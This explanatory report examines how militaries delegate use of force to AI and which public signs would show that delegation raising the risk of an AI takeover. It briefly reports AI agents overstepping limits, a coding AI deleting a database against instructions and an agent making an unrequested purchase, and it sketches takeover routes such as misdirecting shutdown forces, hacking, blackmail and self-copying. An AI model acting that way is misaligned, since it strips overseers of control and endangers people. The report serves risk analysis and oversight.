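# Public signs that military delegation to AI has become a takeover risk

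## How militaries give machines authority to use force

Militaries delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) when they let software carry out or decide parts of the use of force that people used to handle. Armed forces already use AI to help find targets and plan strikes, and a few weapons can choose what to hit after launch. Most of the public debate concerns mistakes and responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, says that the roughly 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons cite operational risk, accountability and the laws of war. A separate worry is that an AI system might one day use its military authority to take control from humans.

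In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's will, and people cannot get it back. The worry starts with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Whatever its goals, such a system would probably achieve them better if nobody could switch it off, which gives it a reason to seek power. People who take this seriously watch armed forces because they have the weapons, and because a government would turn to them if it had to shut down a hostile system by force. An AI that could misdirect or delay the troops sent to shut it down might not need to fire anything. Others think the military route is unlikely, since an AI might get further with money, hacking or persuasion. Most failures of military AI have nothing to do with takeover, such as when a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and endangers the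 farmer.

### The chain of command and its paperwork

Authority to use force starts at the top of a state and passes down through named people. In the United States, it passes from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the combatant commanders, and on through their subordinates to the person at the controls. Each combatant commander directs US forces in a region or for a function such as cyber operations. Commanders at every level can delegate only the authority they have, and they can withhold some of it. A general might let captains approve strikes on open ground but keep every decision about strikes near a hospital.

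Formally, a machine has no place in the chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, defines the chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals." A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." "Giving a machine authority" is therefore shorthand for a commander, who remains responsible, allowing software to take some step toward an attack without a person deciding at that moment.

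American forces write such permissions into four main kinds of document, and other militaries have rough equivalents.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal force | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The Pentagon's civilian leadership | Binds the whole department, but is not a statute | Often public; some are restricted or classified |
| Doctrine | The military services and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Guidance that commanders follow unless circumstances call for something else | Much of it public |
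| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders, with approval from the secretary or president for the most serious matters | Orders; disobeying them is an offense under military law | Mostly secret |
| Operation order | The commander of a particular operation | An order to the units it names, for that operation | Secret, as a rule, at least until the operation is over |

Directives set policy for years at a time, and the most important one here is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how the US military develops, buys and uses weapons that can act on their own. A commentator quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the executive branch can have directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress. For this directive, a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees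 of any change within 30 days, but the change doesn't need Congress's consent. A statute would be harder to undo, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that includes a framework for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill stresses human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

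The White House also gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026 to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official online list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) It is unclear whether an update has come out since, so the definitions below are from the 2023 version. The list also gives some idea of how secrecy works at this level, since most directives are open to anyone, some require a department login, and one is listed only as "Classified Title."

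Doctrine, in the narrow sense, is a military's written account of how it intends to fight, though many people also use the word for directives and rules of engagement. Even in the narrow sense, doctrine can change without outsiders noticing for a while. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, which allows more use of AI in designating targets, and that the news came out in June through internal documents Bloomberg had seen.

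Rules of engagement govern the use of force more directly, telling forces when they may use it, against whom and on whose approval. Commanders keep most of these rules secret because an enemy who knew them could exploit them. An operation order applies all of this to one operation, specifying which unit goes where, when and for what purpose. Commanders often attach the rules of engagement to the order.

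These documents cover different questions, which news coverage tends to miss. Directive 3000.09 deals mainly with what kinds of weapon the department may develop and field. It mostly leaves the question of who must approve a given strike to other documents, by requiring people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to follow the "applicable rules of engagement." The public directive therefore doesn't specify whether a lieutenant needs permission before each attack.

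### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain. US forces divide it into six stages (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but a slightly finer division makes it easier to see where a person may decide. Suppose an army unit is looking for enemy armor on the far side of a river.

1. Detect. A drone's camera picks up six warm shapes on a road. A person has decided where to send the drone. Software may well do the noticing.
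2. Identify. The shapes could be tanks or farm machinery, and they could be anybody's. An analyst may study the video closely, or may only accept or reject a label that software has already attached.
3. Select. From everything on the screen, an officer picks what to attack: these six tanks, say, and not the truck behind them. Software can make this choice too, and the Pentagon's classes of weapon depend on which of the two makes it.
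4. Assign a weapon. The officer matches the target with something that can reach it, weighing range, ammunition and who else is nearby. Orchestration software, which combines sensor data and gives tasks to many weapons at once, can do the matching instead.
5. Approve. A commander with the necessary authority agrees or refuses, sometimes after hearing from a lawyer and seeing an estimate of civilian harm. If the rules demand a human decision before each separate attack, that is per-engagement approval. The alternative is standing authority, which is permission that stays in force until someone withdraws it, such as leave to attack any enemy tank across the river until further notice.
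6. Strike. An operator launches the weapon. With some weapons the operator can still steer or call off the attack. With others the launch is the last human decision.
7. Assess. An analyst, or a program comparing images from before and after, judges whether the strike worked. If it did not, the unit may go back to step 4 and try again.

A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to complete all of these steps, while planners can spend weeks planning a strike on a bridge. The order can also change, since a commander can approve an attack long before a weapon finds a target. Someone who authorizes a drone to find and attack targets in an area for an hour has approved in advance whatever it selects there. The resulting strike could accurately be called human-approved even though nobody approved that particular target.

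### The three classes in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's remaining role once the weapon is active, not directly by how intelligent the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. A person must still perform step 3 on the list above but can hand over much of the rest. Homing missiles that an operator fires and then leaves alone belong in this class if the crew uses them in a way that minimizes the chance that the missile finds anything but the chosen target.

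Much depends on what counts as a specific target group. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. Some cases are less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the drones are doing something very close to selecting targets, although this class of weapon is meant to leave that to a person.

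The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone from 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly carry out the entire kill chain without an operator. That description warrants some caution because it comes from the side the drone was attacking.

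Operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, although people usually treat them as one of three separate levels. The machine selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed to let an operator stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard use is defense against a salvo of incoming missiles, because a crew that had to approve every shot would be too slow. The value of the supervision depends on how likely the operator is to notice a mistake in time.

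Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop" (autonomous with no supervision). These terms match the Pentagon's only roughly.

The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or "systems that are not weapon systems." A program on a headquarters computer that ranks targets or drafts a strike plan seems to fall outside it, even if officers act on whatever it produces. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions through software tools, would fit in the Pentagon's scheme. This is a serious omission for takeover risk, because a system that shapes the decisions of a whole headquarters has more reach than any single drone.

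### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers must build weapons in all three classes so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not guarantee that a person will decide on each attack. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could meet the standard by thinking hard about where to release an autonomous drone before releasing it.

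US policy therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports," as the Congressional Research Service notes. Many autonomous weapons do need a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must give extra approval before development and again before fielding, but those officials can approve them. The official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with this policy. The claim may be accurate about practice, since Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. But the claim is wrong about the directive itself. The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and its definition of an autonomous weapon would make little sense if it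 did.

### One drone, more than one class

The classes depend on the operator's role, so the same machine can belong to more than one. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defense company Anduril. When connected through Lattice, the company's AI software, these drones can recognize and track targets on their own and hunt in coordinated groups under a single operator. By some measures, that makes them autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop" who watches and can intervene, which would put it in the operator-supervised class. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous.

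The evidence is limited to a sales pitch and an interview with the man in charge of selling the drone, and neither shows how soldiers use it in the field. The reasoning still holds, because the Altius stays in the lower class partly by design and partly through standard operating procedure, according to Just Security, and both can be changed if engineers update the software or a commander issues a memo.

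The Department of Defense foresaw that semi-autonomous weapons could be turned into autonomous ones. Its senior review covers weapons that have both modes, and combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. The directive exempts a few uses from this requirement, such as supervised defense against a missile salvo. The requirement is a real barrier, but it is only a rule inside the department, and a drone converted to autonomous use would look the same on the launcher as one that had not been converted.

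## What would count as a sign of takeover risk

Delegation is takeover-relevant if it would materially help a misaligned AI take or keep power against human opposition. Giving a machine more authority to attack can be illegal or reckless without bringing an AI any closer to power.

The definition covers what an AI could do with its authority if it were misaligned, whether or not it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a similar "state of vulnerability." An AI system in that state has, or could get, all the access and abilities it needs to cause a loss of control, and lacks only a trigger, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect most paths from that state to end in loss of control eventually, though they present this as speculation and give no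 probability.

Loss of control is a broader idea than takeover. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If an army's command software crashed during a battle, the army would lose control in this sense without any AI taking over.

### Looking at the authority instead of the AI

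Researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. So Stix and colleagues look at three decisions people make when they deploy an AI, rather than at its capabilities.

The deployment context is where a system works and the job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI that helps the same army choose targets are both military, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. Affordances are the means the system has of affecting the world, such as a data link to a drone. Permissions are the authorizations to use those means. An AI with a link to a drone, for example, may have permission only to read the drone's position.

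This approach suits outsiders because armed forces write permissions down and buy data links with public money, so both leave traces. The inside of an AI model is much harder to read, even for specialists. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that methods for interpreting these models are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

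*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes what a misaligned AI would gain from military delegation. The paper covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought directly between great powers, but its reasoning applies to any armed force. Access to military data and internal communications would help the AI understand its situation better, and the power to issue commands would let it act on that understanding. If it could act without human approval, its harmful behavior could continue for longer before anyone noticed.

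All of this is argument rather than experience. Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control in the 130 works they reviewed. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and two of those involved military deployment. Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their paper and decline to quantify it.

### Five conditions

Military delegation to AI seems to become relevant to takeover risk when five conditions hold at once. This working test draws on the frameworks above, and no military uses it.

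1. The system is general enough to pursue goals of its own in situations its designers did not plan for.
2. It has standing authority, so it can act without a fresh approval each time.
3. Its authority reaches many weapons or units.
4. No human can stop it in time, meaning before it has done something irreversible or made itself harder to stop.
5. Withdrawing the authority would cost so much that the people in charge would hesitate to do it.

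Generality matters because taking power from a state would be a long project full of obstacles. A missile seeker might home in on a bus by mistake, but it could not represent the goal of staying switched on, let alone plan for it. General-purpose AI models can write code, hold conversations and plan many steps ahead, so they are much better candidates for a takeover. Leaving out narrow systems excludes some serious dangers. A bug in a simple program that controlled thousands of drones could kill a great many people, and Stix and colleagues would rightly count that as a loss of control. It would not be a sign of takeover risk, though, because a bug does not try to stop engineers from fixing it.

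The argument for counting standing authority as a sign of takeover risk is that it removes requests for approval, each of which gives a person a chance to notice something odd. An AI that had to ask before each strike would need to deceive someone each time, or wait until the strike it wanted was one a commander would approve. With standing authority, it could choose when to strike. Stix and colleagues give an example from ordinary computing. If an AI has permission to run any code it likes on a machine, it can do so without the user's knowledge, and the human is in practice no longer in the loop. Standing authority is also normal in war, so it is not enough on its own to show takeover risk.

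How much of the armed forces an AI can affect matters because the rest would presumably fight back. An AI that hijacked one drone could kill people, but one that could redirect most of a country's drones, or send false orders to the units that were supposed to shut it down, might win. There is no obvious threshold for the number of weapons, so a sensible measure is what share of its potential opponents the AI could use, mislead or delay. Thousands of separate drones running copies of the same model could also count if the copies could coordinate. The type of weapon matters too, since a few nuclear weapons would matter more than many rifles. Stix and colleagues say that nobody should give an AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

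An off switch doesn't guarantee that a human can stop the system. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail when people have too little time to react. Suppose a headquarters takes 20 minutes to notice that drones are going to the wrong place, 10 minutes to work out that the software is responsible and 5 minutes to cut the link. If the AI can send new orders to the whole fleet in 2 minutes, the cut comes 33 minutes too late, even if the switch works. War makes each step harder. Kempkey and colleagues expect that monitors may lack reliable information from a conflict zone, may be unable to tell whether a rogue AI caused what they see, and may find that nobody has both the jurisdiction and the physical access to shut it down.

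The difficulty of withdrawing AI has to be judged over months and years, whereas stopping a system in time is a matter of minutes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for treating this difficulty as a sign of takeover risk. It starts with business, where companies that let AI make decisions move faster than companies that don't, so competitors have to follow. Once AI sets the pace, people need more AI just to keep up. Workers gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again, and eventually essential systems can't run without the software, so switching it off becomes harder and harder. The paper then applies the same reasoning to armed forces. A military that removed its AI would be weaker than its rivals, so its government would be more or less forced to keep relying on it. On this account, control passes to AI through "a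 series of small, apparently sensible decisions," without anyone seizing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues' account is plausible, but they argue from incentives and give no example of a military that wanted to reverse its delegation to AI and couldn't. Armed forces can also resist becoming dependent by keeping trained people in reserve and holding exercises with the software turned off. Outsiders can sometimes check whether they do this.

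All five conditions are needed because people still have a way out if any one is missing. Depending on which condition is missing, they can outthink a narrow system, refuse its request, fight with forces the AI doesn't reach, shut it down, or go back to the old way of doing things a year later. In practice, all five are matters of degree, and a system that clearly meets four deserves attention before it meets the fifth.

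### Whether AI could make armed forces harder to take over

Using more AI does not always increase the danger. Kempkey and colleagues say AI might strengthen institutions by improving record keeping and coordination and reducing corruption. Software that logged every order and flagged those with no identifiable source would make a false order easier to catch, whether it came from a corrupt colonel or a misaligned AI. If people also kept the power to audit and override the system, giving it more access would not necessarily increase the risk of losing control.

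Kempkey and colleagues think the outcome depends mainly on whether AI assists or replaces the people who oversee decisions. That seems right, so news that an army has abolished the posts of the officers who used to check orders is a stronger sign of risk than news that it has bought AI for its headquarters, which is compatible with either outcome. For fragile states, they are even less sure of the hopeful argument than of the worrying one, because so much depends on the state and on how it adopts the technology.

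There is also some doubt about whether war pushes commanders toward risky delegation. Kempkey and colleagues suspect it does, because delay is a serious disadvantage when the enemy is also adopting AI. But they acknowledge that commanders may instead become more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be disastrous.

### Four systems put to the test

The conditions should separate systems that could plausibly contribute to a takeover from weapons that merely act on their own. Here is how they apply to four kinds of system.

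| | Ship's automatic missile defense | Radar-hunting drone | Language model that only drafts plans | AI agent that assigns tasks to a drone fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General enough to have its own goals | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it runs on a general-purpose model |
| Standing authority | Yes, while switched on | For one flight | No | Usually |
| Reaches many weapons or units | No, one ship | No, one warhead | Only through the people who read it | Yes |
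| No human can stop it in time | True of a single shot, but not of the system | True after launch, if it has no recall link | No | Depends on whether people can bypass it |
| Costly to withdraw | Yes, during an attack | No | Not at first | More so the longer the unit relies on it |

A ship's missile defense shows why autonomy alone is a poor sign of takeover risk. In automatic mode, the system has standing authority to fire at whatever fits its criteria. It can fire faster than a person can intervene, and turning it off during an attack would be very dangerous. Navies have used such systems for decades, but they bring no AI closer to power because the software performs one task and controls only one ship's defenses.

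A radar-hunting drone such as Israel's Harpy is in some ways the more alarming machine, because if a drone of this kind has no link for an operator to call it back, it meets the condition about stopping more literally than anything else in the table. But its authority lasts for one flight, which ends when it destroys one radar, and even a thousand such drones would only hunt radars.

A language model that drafts plans is general, and a whole headquarters may read what it writes, but it has no authority because an officer has to adopt the plan. The protection this gives depends on the officer. If officers sign whatever the model produces, it has something close to standing authority, although no order grants it. This is a realistic worry because people tend to trust automated advice too much, and the rules would not show it happening.

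The agent that assigns tasks to a drone fleet fits the five conditions best. According to Fujimoto and Benz, defense contractors have already built command software that tasks drones automatically, and have formed partnerships with AI companies to use their most advanced models in military applications. This doesn't show that any existing product meets all five conditions. Some tasking software is closer to a program that plans delivery routes than to an AI with aims. The same product could also pose very different risks in two armies, depending on details that would not appear in a brochure, such as whether a human can reach the drones through a link the agent does not control, and whether the unit still has enough people to fly them without the agent.

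### What makes a sign useful

Outsiders can rarely check the five conditions directly, so they must rely on signs. Four changes would be fairly closely related to those conditions: rules of engagement that stop requiring approval for each strike, software agents that assign tasks to many weapons, AI access to command networks, and decisions to waive or rewrite the senior review of autonomous weapons.

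Intelligence services have long faced the similar problem of telling when a secretive country is preparing to attack. From about 1948, American agencies listed things the Soviet Union would probably do before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, assesses these lists in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), which she first wrote as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. She thought that analysts learned a great deal from writing the lists, but that merely ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would. Even a major crisis might involve only a small fraction of the listed actions, and intelligence services would see only some of those.

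It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a sign of takeover risk. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a meeting where military planners tried to agree on what "unambiguous warning" of a war would be. After more than 90 minutes they were no closer to agreement and, if anything, further apart. Four properties make a sign of delegation worth watching: diagnosticity, visibility, lead time and resistance to manipulation.

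A sign's diagnosticity is how much more likely the sign is if the suspected condition holds than if it doesn't. Heuer (1999) made this idea central to a method for weighing evidence in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles originally written for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then judges which items help to tell the explanations apart. Spending on military AI has little diagnosticity because it is rising both in countries that keep tight human control and in countries that don't. A rule that lets software approve its own strikes is more diagnostic. But diagnosticity always depends on the alternative explanations, and Heuer warns in the same chapter that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. For example, an army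 that stops requiring approval for each engagement may be handing authority to software, or it may just be trusting its lieutenants more because the war is going badly.

Visibility is the chance that an outsider would see the sign if it were there. Arms control inspectors have sometimes been able to rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. There is no equivalent for AI, since satellites cannot photograph software permissions and most rules of engagement are secret. So when outsiders see nothing, they have to work out whether nothing happened or they had no way of knowing. Grabo insisted on this distinction. A report of no troop movements meant little to her unless she knew which parts of the country the observer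 had visited.

Lead time is the time between a sign becoming visible and the danger it warns of being in place. A National Intelligence University monograph (2024) includes sufficient lead time among the basic principles of warning, so that decision-makers can make a decision and carry it out. For new technologies, the time to act may run out early. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) warn in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that once a technology is in use, it may be too late to shape how people use it.

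Lead time varies widely, even for conventional invasions. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20–21, 1968 had moved to the border on May 7–8, more than three months earlier, but the Soviet Union prepared its 1956 invasion of Hungary in a few days. Software can change in less time than either invasion took to prepare. Outsiders also learn of events late, so Grabo told analysts to file information by the date something happened, not the date they heard about it. If a general signs an order in January, the new system is in full use by April, and a newspaper first reports it in June, the lead time is minus two months.

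A sign that analysts accept only when it is certain may be very reliable but come too late to help. In the summer of 1950, the United States received many reports that Chinese troops were heading north toward Korea. The analysts who kept the official record of Chinese forces would not list additional units in Manchuria until they had firmly identified them, and Grabo estimated that this standard of proof delayed the warning by at least six weeks. China launched its major offensive in late November.

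The remaining property is resistance to manipulation, because several parties might want to mislead. A government may wish to seem more restrained or more formidable than it is. Companies exaggerate what their products can do. A misaligned AI would have reasons to look harmless, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. The signs hardest to fake are those that require a large sacrifice. Grabo contrasted a propaganda campaign, which takes little effort, with calling up half a million reservists, which no government does lightly or just for show. In the case of AI, disbanding the units that used to do the work by hand is a much larger sacrifice than a ministerial speech about human control, and it also makes the delegation harder to reverse.

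These properties often conflict. Disbanding a unit is hard to fake and often visible, but the delegation may be well established by then. A draft policy can appear years earlier, when it is still easy to change, but it may never take effect.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a sign should change someone's mind. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

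Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain military has takeover-relevant delegation under way. The observer is watching for a sign that appears in 60% of cases where such delegation is under way and 20% of cases where it is not. Among 100 militaries in the same position, 10 would have the delegation under way, and 6 of those would show the sign. Of the other 90, 18 would also show it. The delegation is therefore under way in 6 of the 24 militaries that show the sign, so seeing it should raise the observer's estimate to 25%.

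Odds make it easier to add further evidence. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sign's diagnosticity as a number, here 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.

| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
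| The first sign appears | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The first sign appears, and so does an independent second sign | 3, then 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| The first sign appears, and a second sign merely follows from it | 3, then 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The first sign does not appear | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 1 to 18 | about 5% |

Two signs are independent here if, once the observer knows whether delegation is under way, learning about one doesn't change the chance of the other. Suppose an army drops per-engagement approval, and a month later its training manual changes to match. The manual would have changed anyway once the rules did, so it adds no evidence, even though it may be reported as separate news. Real signs often overlap only partly. If the second sign overlapped with the first enough to lower its likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, the estimate would rise from 25% to 40% instead of 57%.

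The table's last row applies only if the observer would have seen the sign had it appeared. Suppose that secrecy hides the sign half the time. The chance of seeing it is then 0.3 if delegation is under way and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio is still 3, so seeing the sign is as informative as before. But seeing nothing now lowers the estimate only from 10% to about 8%, and the more secretive the military is, the smaller this drop becomes.

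The starting estimate also matters. Someone who starts at 1% and sees both independent signs should end at about 11%, compared with 57% for the observer who started at 10%. We have no history from which to work out the right starting estimate, so reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree widely. They should at least agree on which way a sign should shift their estimates, and roughly by how much.

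### Takeover without granted authority

An AI might acquire weapons without any military's approval. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI agent that someone releases without safeguards. It could steal money through hacking, as North Korea has done, use the money to run copies of itself in scattered data centers, and blackmail people who got in its way. In another of their scenarios, such an AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to make and release biological weapons.

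There is already some evidence that AI systems can exceed the authority people have given them. Stix and colleagues describe a coding AI that deleted an entire database despite explicit instructions not to change anything, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Kempkey and colleagues cite more recent incidents, including one that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in July 2026. Deleting a database is far less serious than seizing power, but a capable AI could presumably also break into a military network, and no directive or contract would reveal the intrusion.

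The objection is correct, and it limits what the signs can show, because they track only one route to takeover. If that route accounted for, say, a fifth of the total risk, proof that no military had delegated anything dangerous would leave the other four-fifths in place. The signs are still useful because an AI that began with theft or blackmail would at some point have to deal with the armed forces, which would be much easier if it already ran part of them. Authority that a military has granted is also easier to misuse unnoticed than access that an AI has stolen, since nobody is surprised to see the system giving orders.

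These signs also don't show whether an AI is misaligned, because an army could give the same authority, with the same paperwork, to an obedient system or a treacherous one. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that militaries under pressure may deploy AI before making it safe, so signs of haste are a good reason to ask about testing, but they are not evidence about any particular system. Getting that evidence requires studying how the AI behaves. Chin and colleagues cite a separate proposal for indicators of this kind, such as scheming, deception and acquiring resources without authorization. The risk of takeover can be much lower than the chance of delegation. If the chance of takeover-relevant delegation were 57%, and the chance that the AI was misaligned and would make a successful bid for power were 1%, the risk from this route would be a little under 0.6%.

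## Rules of engagement that stop requiring approval for each strike

The first sign is a rule with no end date that lets software choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armies can move to such a rule gradually, because several kinds of permission lie between a human decision on every strike and no human decision.

| Step | What a commander approves | Example of an order | Human approvals for 200 strikes |
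|---|---|---|---|
| Per-engagement approval | One attack on one target | "Hit that tank." | 200 |
| Target-group approval | Attacks on a particular set of targets that someone has found | "Destroy the six tanks on the river road." | 40 |
| Area approval | Attacks on any target of a certain type, within a boundary and a time limit | "Destroy any tank between the river and the railway before 6 p.m." | 14 |
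| Mission approval | Whatever attacks a particular task requires | "Keep enemy armor off the bridge until our troops have crossed." | 2 |
| Standing authority | Attacks of a certain kind until someone withdraws the permission | "Destroy any enemy armor in this sector until further notice." | None after the first order |

The last column uses invented numbers for a brigade that makes 200 strikes in a week. It assumes five targets per group, area approvals that last 12 hours, and two missions. The ladder covers only permission that commanders give to software. Letting lieutenants approve strikes that used to need a colonel does not count, because a person still decides on every attack.

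Standing authority is the only step that meets the second of the five conditions for takeover-relevant delegation, that the system can act without a fresh approval. If every officer at headquarters stopped answering, attacks under per-engagement approval would stop at once. Under the next three steps, they would stop a little later, when the six tanks were gone, at 6 p.m. or when the troops were across, but under standing authority they would continue. A misaligned AI with an expiring permission has to get a person to renew it, and that person may look at what the AI has been doing. If the permission never expires, people have to notice the problem unprompted, agree on it and act.

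Mission approval is the hardest step to place, because a mission such as "win control of the air" could last for years. Approval for a vague task with no end date amounts to standing authority, as does a 12-hour area approval that a computer automatically renews every morning. Where an approval belongs depends on how it would end in practice.

Standing authority still meets only one of the five conditions, and a simple program can have it without being able to plan anything.

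### How a rule can loosen while its wording stays the same

The Pentagon's term "specific target group" covers a "particular formation" of tanks, but apparently not tanks in general. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered. The example shows how easily a category meant for one formation can expand to cover tanks in general.

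Suppose a commander approves an attack on one tank formation, which is target-group approval. The swarm arrives 20 minutes later, after the tanks have driven off to find cover. At 30 kilometers an hour, each tank could have traveled 10 kilometers, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. A drone then finds a tank inside that circle. If another drone has followed every vehicle since the first sighting, the software can determine whether this tank belonged to the formation. If not, it can check only that the object is a tank of the right type inside the circle. An attack on that basis amounts to area approval, even though the order has not changed.

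According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the link between the commander's judgment and the target. It is also unclear how far the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

The directive partly addresses the problem. The Congressional Research Service says weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions," and otherwise must stop or get more input from the operator. Under a cautious reading, the swarm would give up or ask the operator. But a commander who wanted those tanks destroyed might well say that hunting them down was always the intention. Jamming can also prevent the drones from reaching the operator, which gives units a practical reason to prefer the looser reading.

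That reading can stretch further once a unit has accepted it. If the swarm launches an hour after the sighting, the radius grows to 30 kilometers and the area to about 2,800 square kilometers, nine times as large. Engineers could have a similar effect by loosening how closely a tank must match the original sighting. These changes might not appear in any order the brigade issues. Gerald Mako, who studies military AI at Cambridge, warns in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that US forces could come to treat such practices as normal while policymakers are still trying to regulate them.

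### Where drones in Ukraine stand on the ladder

Most drone strikes in Ukraine still seem to involve a human decision. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a typical mission by either side, in which a pilot flies the drone, another person watches the sensors, an engineer prepares the explosives and a commander decides whether to attack. Both armies want more automation because it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target, and drones now carry out roughly 80% of their strike missions.

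Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, is a good test case because it was spectacular and used AI. According to Just Security, each quadcopter could correct its course after losing the pilot's signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and detonate on its own on impact. But operators picked the final target groups on their screens. At most, then, approval of each strike gave way to approval of each target group, and that permission expired once the drones were used up. An observer who took the operation as a sign of takeover risk would have been reacting to its range and damage rather than to the authority given to AI.

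Drone swarms can be harder to classify. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which an operator marks an area and the drones then decide among themselves when and how to strike. This is target-group approval if the area is a trench that scouts have already identified, but area approval if the drones are supposed to find out what is there.

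The evidence conflicts on whether Russia's V2U drone is fully autonomous. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" (autonomy aboard the drone itself), though Russia has come closest. Yet they call the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage, and later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

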